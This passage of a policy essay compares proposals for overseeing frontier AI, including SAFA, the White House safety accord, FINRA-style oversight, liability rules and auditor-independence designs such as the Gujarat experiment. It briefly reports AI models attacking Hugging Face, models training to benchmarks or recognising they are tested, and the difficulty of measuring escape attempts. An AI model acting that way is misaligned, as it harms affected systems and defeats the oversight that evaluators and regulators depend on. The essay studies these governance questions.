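3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and replaces any that have become saturated.
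5. Once the process has proved reliable, it becomes compulsory, and developers cannot deploy a frontier model in the United States unless it passes.

The industry would probably pay most of the cost, because the body would need a lot of computing power and staff who could earn high salaries at the companies they were testing. Under the essay's plan, the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but the essay doesn't specify how many. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should have a majority and the body should ideally be running by the end of the year.

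Quarterly updates would keep AI tests current much better than the five-year reviews common for formal standards. The proposal is weaker on who writes the tests. The body would at first develop them in consultation with developers, and only "eventually" write its own secret tests that developers could not train for. A legal mandate "could quickly follow" once the process worked, so tests that the companies helped write might become legally required before the independent ones existed.

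Hassabis does not ask for any protection from lawsuits, so the test he describes would only be a minimum requirement. But a compulsory test might impress a jury more than a voluntary one, and a company that had paid for the test and waited for the result would have a good reason to ask Congress for something in return.

### The public-private plan stalls

On August 4 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Their concern was reasonable, because companies can't prepare for or object to rules they can't read.

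The White House also considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order on it. The plan stalled after Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that summarizes The Information's reporting. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. The explanations may both be right, because officials who already disliked the order could have cited the executives' objections.

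Zuckerberg and Huang had questioned the need for new AI regulation in general, and both had commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains large models, so it gains when more companies can afford to compete. Meta would have faced a regulator whose strongest supporters were its rivals. These interests are as relevant as those of the companies on the other side, though they do not make the objections wrong.

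The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. In the terms of Wei and colleagues' interviews, this let the companies set the agenda. Officials might later amend or reject the agreed standards, but they would start from the companies' list of what to measure.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

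李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accrediting auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted to supplement its testing, but the group had not decided how to divide the work.

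SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Membership rules were still undecided. Candidates for chair, chief executive and science adviser included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and Beth Barnes, the founder of the nonprofit evaluator METR. The group had not yet approached all the candidates.

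These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plans, and the plans may have changed since. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced its launch, its leaders or any standards.

### How FINRA works and what its record shows

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that break them. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm can't escape a strict rule by resigning.

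The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and can overrule it. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, and most of them can't take effect without its approval. It can also change or delete a rule already in force. A broker whom FINRA punishes, or a firm that it refuses to admit, can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, and can penalize it or remove its directors if it fails to enforce its own rules.

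The right of appeal mostly protects brokers. A customer who thinks FINRA let a broker off too lightly cannot appeal, although the SEC can bring its own case. Customers can also bring their own claims, because obeying FINRA's rules does not give a broker immunity. Their contracts usually require them to bring these claims in arbitration, which FINRA runs.

The worst scandal in this system happened under FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, which owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and earned the gap between their buying and selling prices. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. The gap on those stocks was therefore usually at least a quarter of a dollar instead of an eighth. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and later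 sold them paid an extra $125 as a result. When newspapers reported the study that May, dealers in several of the biggest stocks began quoting odd eighths almost at once.

In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its dealers, and found that the dealers had too much influence over how the NASD regulated them. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' antitrust claims. The SEC had supervised the NASD for more than half a century, but it was two academics who exposed the problem, and they could do so because Nasdaq's prices were public. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an AI standards body that kept its tests and results secret.

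FINRA's later record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources that certificates sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be fraudulent. It failed to act on them, and the fraud grew to about $7 billion before it collapsed in 2009. The SEC did no better, although some of its staff had been suspicious since 1997. But in 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and other failures, which suggests it will punish a large and popular member.

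### The checks SAFA would lack

Hassabis's plan follows FINRA's design fairly closely, because the federal government would oversee the standards body. SAFA, as reported, includes the industry's role in that design but not the government's.

| Check on FINRA | SAFA as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nearly every broker must join by law | Membership rules undecided, and no law requires anyone to join |
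| The SEC approves most rules and can change them | No government oversight |
| Firms can appeal to the SEC and the courts | No public appeal process |
| The SEC can penalize FINRA for lax enforcement | Nobody has this power |
| Board members from the public outnumber those from the industry | Board undecided |

Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, SAFA could probably do little more than criticize or expel a company, or refuse to accredit its auditor. Expulsion would hurt a company only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

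Without government supervision, SAFA and its members would also be exposed to lawsuits that FINRA is partly protected from. Courts generally do not let people sue FINRA for damages over how it regulates, because it is doing a job Congress assigned. SAFA would be closer to the American Association of Blood Banks, which had to pay a patient in New Jersey for negligently advising against a test. Courts have also exempted some SEC-supervised conduct from antitrust law. SAFA's members would have no such exemption, so a rival whose model they unfairly excluded could bring a case like *Hydrolevel* or *Allied Tube*. Hassabis's idea that a standards body might coordinate a slowdown would be especially risky without government approval, because competitors who agree to delay their products are restraining trade, even if their reasons are good.

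These risks may discourage the companies from writing a careless or unfair standard. They may also lead the companies to ask Congress for official status, which would reduce the risks.

If Congress gave SAFA official status, it would probably also have to put SAFA under government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA likely could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much power the government may give a private body. Letting SAFA keep models off the market would therefore be legally risky unless a government agency could overrule its decisions.

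### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety agreement at the White House. It goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the second reflecting Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer of frontier models should have:

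1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

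The agreement adds no legal requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The agreement also does not appear to set a date for hiring the outside auditors, so a company that had not hired one by December 31, 2026, might face criticism but would not clearly have broken its promise.

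The third and fourth layers address a weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. An outside auditor with access to those warnings could have taken them to the board. But each company hires its own auditor, and the agreement doesn't stop it from choosing a lenient one.

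Desai (2026) makes this criticism in detail in *Schellman CEO*. The agreement does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, an assessor might agree to leave the worst risks out of its review, or might have helped design the controls it was reviewing. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Rules that required accredited assessors would bring Schellman business and could exclude technically stronger researchers who lack accreditation. Readers can still confirm the gap by reading the four layers.

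The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start," and Zuckerberg used the same words. They may have had different next steps in mind, since Amodei favors binding regulation and Zuckerberg had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator.

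In court, the agreement may be more useful against the companies than for them. If a signatory never hired an auditor and its model then caused harm that an audit would probably have prevented, the injured person could argue that six leading companies had accepted audits as a reasonable precaution. A company that falsely told the public it had kept the promise could also face a deceptive advertising claim. The FTC usually brings such cases at the federal level, but Duball notes that Trump left it out when he named the agencies that would deal with AI's bad actors.

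### Federal legislation

Congress had proposals to consider well before the September agreement. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, a day after Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). By the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

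Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Putting a government agency in charge would remove the industry's formal control of the test, but the FAA's history shows that industry can keep much of the practical control. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would also have trouble hiring experts, probably more than the FAA does.

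The FAA is a better model for liability. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that federal aviation law does not generally displace state claims over defective aircraft designs. A manufacturer needs an FAA certificate to sell an airplane, but a crash victim's family can still try to prove that the design was unsafe. A compulsory AI test could work the same way.

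Whether a federal statute blocks negligence claims might depend on a few words about state law. The claims in *Riegel* failed because the medical device statute used the word "requirements," while the claim in *Sprietsma* went ahead because the boat safety statute used the phrase "law or regulation." If Congress made frontier models pass a federal test and barred states from imposing further "requirements," a person injured by a certified model might lose a negligence claim, even though the statute never mentioned lawsuits. If Congress wrote "law or regulation" instead, the statute could override California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 without blocking the negligence claim.

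Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by stating that ordinary injury claims survive, but the car safety statute in *Geier* included such a statement and the Court still rejected the airbag claim.

The table compares the national plans. Unlike the RISE Act, none of them would limit liability.

| Measure | Who writes the tests | Does passing limit liability? | Does state law survive? | Status |
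|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Not proposed | Not discussed | Proposal |
| SAFA | Undecided, but the body would set the standards | No | Yes | Planned, with no launch announced |
| Joint Commitment | No common test yet | No | Yes | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

Neither a private group such as SAFA nor a promise made at the White House can grant immunity. The companies know they can still be sued. Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims," and OpenAI faces a class action in California over the attack on Hugging Face.

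SAFA's standards could still gain legal influence soon after they appear, as evidence of care, as "industry-consensus best practices" under California's SB 53, or as tests that a state IVO adopts.

### The arguments about capture

Supporters of an industry body usually start with the problems of a government regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The June dispute supports this view, since the administration froze one company's products without a published rule. A president who can block models can also use that power against companies that criticize the government, so government control does not always serve the public interest. But this is an argument for independence from both government and industry, and SAFA would be independent only of the government.

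Londono, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, also prefers self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the September agreement a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. From that point of view, a non-binding agreement has the advantage that companies can drop a measure that proves useless, which is hard to do with a statute.

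Among the critics who know the industry well are Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation was not enough, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg, who also criticized it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's risks takes "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics." Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organization, whether or not it solves anything. The companies could answer this complaint by publishing a standard that at least one of them currently fails.

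Other people fear that SAFA will keep competitors out, especially developers of open-weight models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their AI revenue from models they keep on their own computers. If SAFA required developers to fix dangerous faults within a week of finding them, its founders could easily comply by updating the models they run themselves. Developers of open-weight models would find it almost impossible to comply, because they cannot change the copies that other people have already downloaded.

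The rule might also be justified. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which is a safety problem, and Axios reports Hassabis's warning that such models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. Hassabis added that the big companies' own future models would be dangerous too. In the similar dispute over plastic conduit, the steel companies had money at stake, but the concern about toxic fumes was not invented. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a rule that burdens open-weight developers would be evidence of capture only if it went further than safety required and the founders had intended it to.

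Exempting less capable models, as Hassabis proposes, would spare most startups and universities, but it would do less for open-weight developers near the frontier. Leaving them out of SAFA's first round spares them the cost of its tests for now, but they may have no vote when the founders write the standards that will later apply to them.

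## Designs that keep a protected test from going stale

SAFA's founders have not published its rules, and most of the measures that would give AI companies strong protection for passing a test are still bills. The rules and the bills could therefore still include safeguards against a weak or outdated test. Safeguards that limit what a company gains by passing belong in a statute, while those that affect who writes the test, who runs it and when it changes belong in a standards body's rules. Other industries offer good evidence for revising tests and for changing who picks the auditor, but the case for the other safeguards rests mostly on reasoning and past failures.

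### Limiting what a company gains by passing

The simplest safeguard is to give companies that pass the test a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity. If the test misses a danger, an injured person can still win by proving that the company was careless. Ohio's HB 628 also uses a presumption but makes it almost impossible to rebut. A better statute would let ordinary carelessness rebut the presumption, keep the usual standard of proof, and allow expert evidence that the test itself was too weak, as Colorado's courts do for blood banks. Companies would have less certainty, since one that passed could still face a trial. Nobody appears to have measured how much more care companies take under a presumption than under immunity.

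A legislature could also limit protection to the hazards that the test measured. Under that limit, the Class 0 grade on Grenfell's panels would have been no defense to a claim about their flammable core. HB 628 already includes such a limit, and American negligence law requires a similar match between an accident and the purpose of the safety regulation that a company broke.

The limit would cause disputes about where a hazard begins and ends. Suppose a test consists of single questions about medicines, and a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose three hours into a conversation. The company would argue that the test covered medical advice, and the patient would argue that it did not cover long conversations. A statute could prevent many of these disputes by requiring the publisher to list what the test leaves out, as MLCommons already does for AILuminate.

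Narrow protection also gives companies less reason to take the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people." It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. But narrow protection does less harm than a narrow duty to test, because injured people can still sue over anything the protection doesn't cover.

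Some companies know that a test misses something, as Philip Morris and Arconic did. A statute could end a company's protection once the company learns of a serious risk that the test misses, unless it promptly reports the risk and takes reasonable steps to reduce it. Companies could avoid this rule by not looking for risks, so the statute would also have to cover risks that a reasonably careful company would have found. A short period of protection after an honest report could ease any remaining worry companies might have that their own research would be used against them.

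Proving what a company knew is hard when the evidence is in its own files. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national register of advanced AI models that could help. Developers would have to tell the government what tests they had run and what they knew about each model's capabilities and risks, with penalties for fraud or omissions. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Hadfield wants governments to learn about AI from the register, not to help people sue, and the entries would be confidential. But each entry would record what a company knew at the time, and courts could use it as evidence if the law let them see it.

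### Expiry dates and revision after incidents

The FTC's cigarette guidance lasted more than 40 years partly because it stayed in force until somebody withdrew it. A statute could instead make a test's legal effect expire after, say, 18 months unless a public body renewed it. It could also require an early review after a serious incident involving a hazard the test covers, or once nearly every model gets a top score.

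*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to the results for a single company. An accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, if an auditor approved a chatbot on the assumption that it could not send emails, the approval would end when the developer enabled email. Major releases and serious incidents would also lead to new reviews.

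Expiry dates would make companies pay for repeated testing, which is hardest on small ones. A test might also expire before its replacement was ready, and what happens then affects how hard companies work on the replacement. In Europe, late standards led legislators to postpone companies' duties under the AI Act. If companies instead lost their protection when a test expired, they would have a reason to finish the replacement on time, though perhaps also to rush it.

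Reviews after an incident depend on someone outside the company hearing about it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out California's SB 53, advises the state to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. It also warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed. An expiry date is one way for governments to act early without making a mistake permanent.

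### The small-overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body funded by American car insurers, shows how a tester can act on evidence that its test is out of date. In 1995 it began crashing cars into a barrier that covered 40% of the front end. Eventually nearly every new car earned the top rating of good, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. Research from 2009 examined frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of good-rated cars. Nearly a quarter were small-overlap crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree. The impact in these crashes often misses the structures that absorb most of the force.

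In 2012 IIHS added a test in which the driver's-side 25% of a car's front end hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. It started with luxury and near-luxury cars because they usually get new safety features first. Of the first 11 cars tested, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models), according to Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012). According to Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*, the president of IIHS said that most carmakers designed their vehicles to do well in the existing tests.

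Thirteen carmakers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of the redesigned vehicles earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016). IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by 2023 virtually every vehicle tested was rated good.

The ratings also correspond to fewer deaths. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that, after adjusting for differences such as the driver's age and the car's weight, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could have been due to chance. These figures cover all frontal crashes because the researchers could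 not isolate small-overlap ones, where the effect is probably much larger. If small-overlap crashes accounted for a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference in other crashes, a 12% reduction overall would mean about 48% in small-overlap crashes.

Publicity probably gave carmakers part of their incentive, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) found that sales of the Volvo S60, one of the two good-rated cars, were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before it, which was a slow week. Compared with the week before that, S60 sales were up only about 16%, and Volvo's total sales were down.

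IIHS was in a good position to change its test. Insurers fund it, and they gain when cars become safer because they pay for crashes. It also did not need carmakers' votes. A good rating carried no legal protection, so no carmaker could complain that a harder test had taken away a defense. If the 1995 test had given carmakers immunity, they would have had much more reason to fight the new one.

Even IIHS did not keep all its tests up to date. It left the 1995 test largely alone until 2022, when it began to assess back-seat protection, and it made no major update to its side-impact test from 2003 to 2021. By then nearly every new model was rated good. IIHS mostly kept its program useful by adding tests for new hazards. IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, but it assumes that the share of good-rated cars would never have risen without the tests.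 Regulation and better technology would surely have raised it somewhat.

### Hidden and rotating test items

A company that knows exactly what a test contains can prepare for those items and little else. For example, in 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver's side and ran the same crash on the passenger's side, which carmakers had no reason to expect. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one did well enough for a good rating, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The driver's side really was safer, but some carmakers had protected only the side that IIHS tested. IIHS began rating both sides the next year.

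MLCommons already keeps its official prompts secret, and an AI consortium could go further by replacing some of its test items every few months and publishing the old ones. Outsiders could then check the judging once the items were no longer useful for cheating. The consortium could also occasionally test variants of the usual items, such as the same dangerous requests in another language. A much lower score on the variants would suggest that the developer had trained for the test.

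Changing items makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's, a problem the FTC gave as a reason for not changing its cigarette test. Using both old and new items for one round would show how much harder the new ones were. Secrecy is a more serious problem when the law rewards passing, because companies and injured people should be able to read the rule that decides a case. A statute could require the consortium to publish the hazards, the scoring rules and the passing mark while keeping current items secret. Even with fresh items, a model may recognize that it is being tested.

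### Seats and money for outsiders

The blood banks' association decided in closed sessions, and the steel companies packed a meeting. A consortium could prevent both by publishing its votes and limiting the share of them cast by people with a financial stake. The limit should depend on who pays a member, not on the category the member claims, because a self-employed consultant to AI companies could otherwise take a seat meant for the public.

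Mueller and Yoo argue that careful design and government support can manage the risk of capture more efficiently than abandoning private standards would. They also point out that the people with the most technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, while those best placed to speak for the public often lack the technical knowledge to write a workable standard. A rule about seats cannot fix this, so public-interest members need engineers who work for them. Four engineers at $800,000 a year, the top salary Mueller and Yoo mention for a new AI PhD, would cost $3.2 million a year, more than the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025.

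A levy on large AI companies could pay for this if a public body distributed the money, but there is little evidence that it would work. The EU already pays four organizations to represent outside interests in standards work, and they still struggle to keep up. Adding more outsiders would probably also slow decisions, which is a problem when tests go out of date quickly.

### The Gujarat experiment

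Outside auditors are a poor safeguard if the companies they audit can choose and pay them. The best evidence on how to change this comes from factories in India. In 1996, the state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors evidently skipped some of them.

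Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, about half the plants kept the old system and a randomly chosen half had a new one with four features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
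2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they attracted less attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a report. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms.

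Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the new system. This modest reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

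The experiment cannot show which of the four features mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues think the features depend on one another. For instance, an auditor could still take a bribe if random assignment were the only safeguard, and repeat readings alone would not stop an auditor from winning business by being known as lenient. This is a reason to be skeptical of laws that adopt only one of the features. California's SB 813 bars fees that depend on an audit's result, but it lets companies choose their IVO.

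The new system cost an extra 21,000 rupees per audit, plus the cost of the repeat readings, and the researchers had to raise the money for the central fund. That is cheap for a pollution audit, but repeating a fifth of an AI audit could take scarce experts and a lot of computing power. The results also come from one industry program in one state, so the effect may not be the same size for AI companies.

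### Auditors for AI companies

AI companies mostly choose their own outside assessors. Many are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. If that body also assigned assessors to companies, the arrangement would be close to the Gujarat system.

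Even independent audits can be shallow, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess individual systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct an audit at the third or fourth level. The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

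If a statute rewarded companies for "an audit" of any level, they would have little legal reason to buy more than the cheapest one. A legislature could instead treat a first-level audit as evidence of care and reserve a presumption for deeper audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, provided these don't leave a gap in liability. Such protection makes it safer to look for faults, unlike immunity for developers, which reduces the legal risk of leaving faults unfixed.

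The paper also recommends an official body to audit the auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Its authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organizations that could benefit from more demand for assessments. Waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. For example, one of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, works at OpenAI.

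Regulatory markets, the idea behind Ball's plan for private regulators, differ from Gujarat's approach. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy its regulation from one of these firms but can choose which. Hadfield hopes this will draw private investment and invention into regulation, where governments lack expertise.

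If companies can choose their regulator, a regulator can gain customers by testing better or more cheaply, but also by being lenient. Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, along with much of the reward for better testing. Government could preserve some of the incentive to improve while discouraging leniency by letting companies choose, having a second team repeat a sample of each regulator's tests, and revoking the licenses of regulators whose results the second team could not reproduce. The Gujarat results make repeat testing look promising, but the experiment did not try it in a market where companies could choose who tested them.

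### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, desks in its offices and about as much access as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR largely meets this condition because it is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

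METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions of certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
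| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors |
| Who checks the auditor's work | In practice, almost nobody | Engineering colleges | Readers of its published reports |
| Who receives the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public, after any redactions |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. This is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know that something is missing.

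The review also showed why outsiders need to see more than a company publishes. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below two but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement left out most of this uncertainty, though it was not false.

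SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, pointing out that METR has a small staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and its review is evidence that they do not keep it quiet. The power to end access is a more serious problem, because an assessor that angers the company could lose access to every later model. In Gujarat's new system, a plant could not dismiss its auditor.

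OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), give them the right to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if OpenAI released the model in the meantime.

These weaknesses are tolerable while the agreements are voluntary and earn the companies no legal protection. A statute that rewarded companies for having embedded assessors should also fix how long the assessors have access and let a public body settle disputes about redactions. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support such assessors, including their funding and independence.

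Independent assessors are also of limited use until they know how to measure the danger. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat a reading with the same equipment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' training may only have taught models to do well on existing benchmarks. A legislature could therefore withhold protection for a hazard until independent teams can test the same model for it and get similar results.
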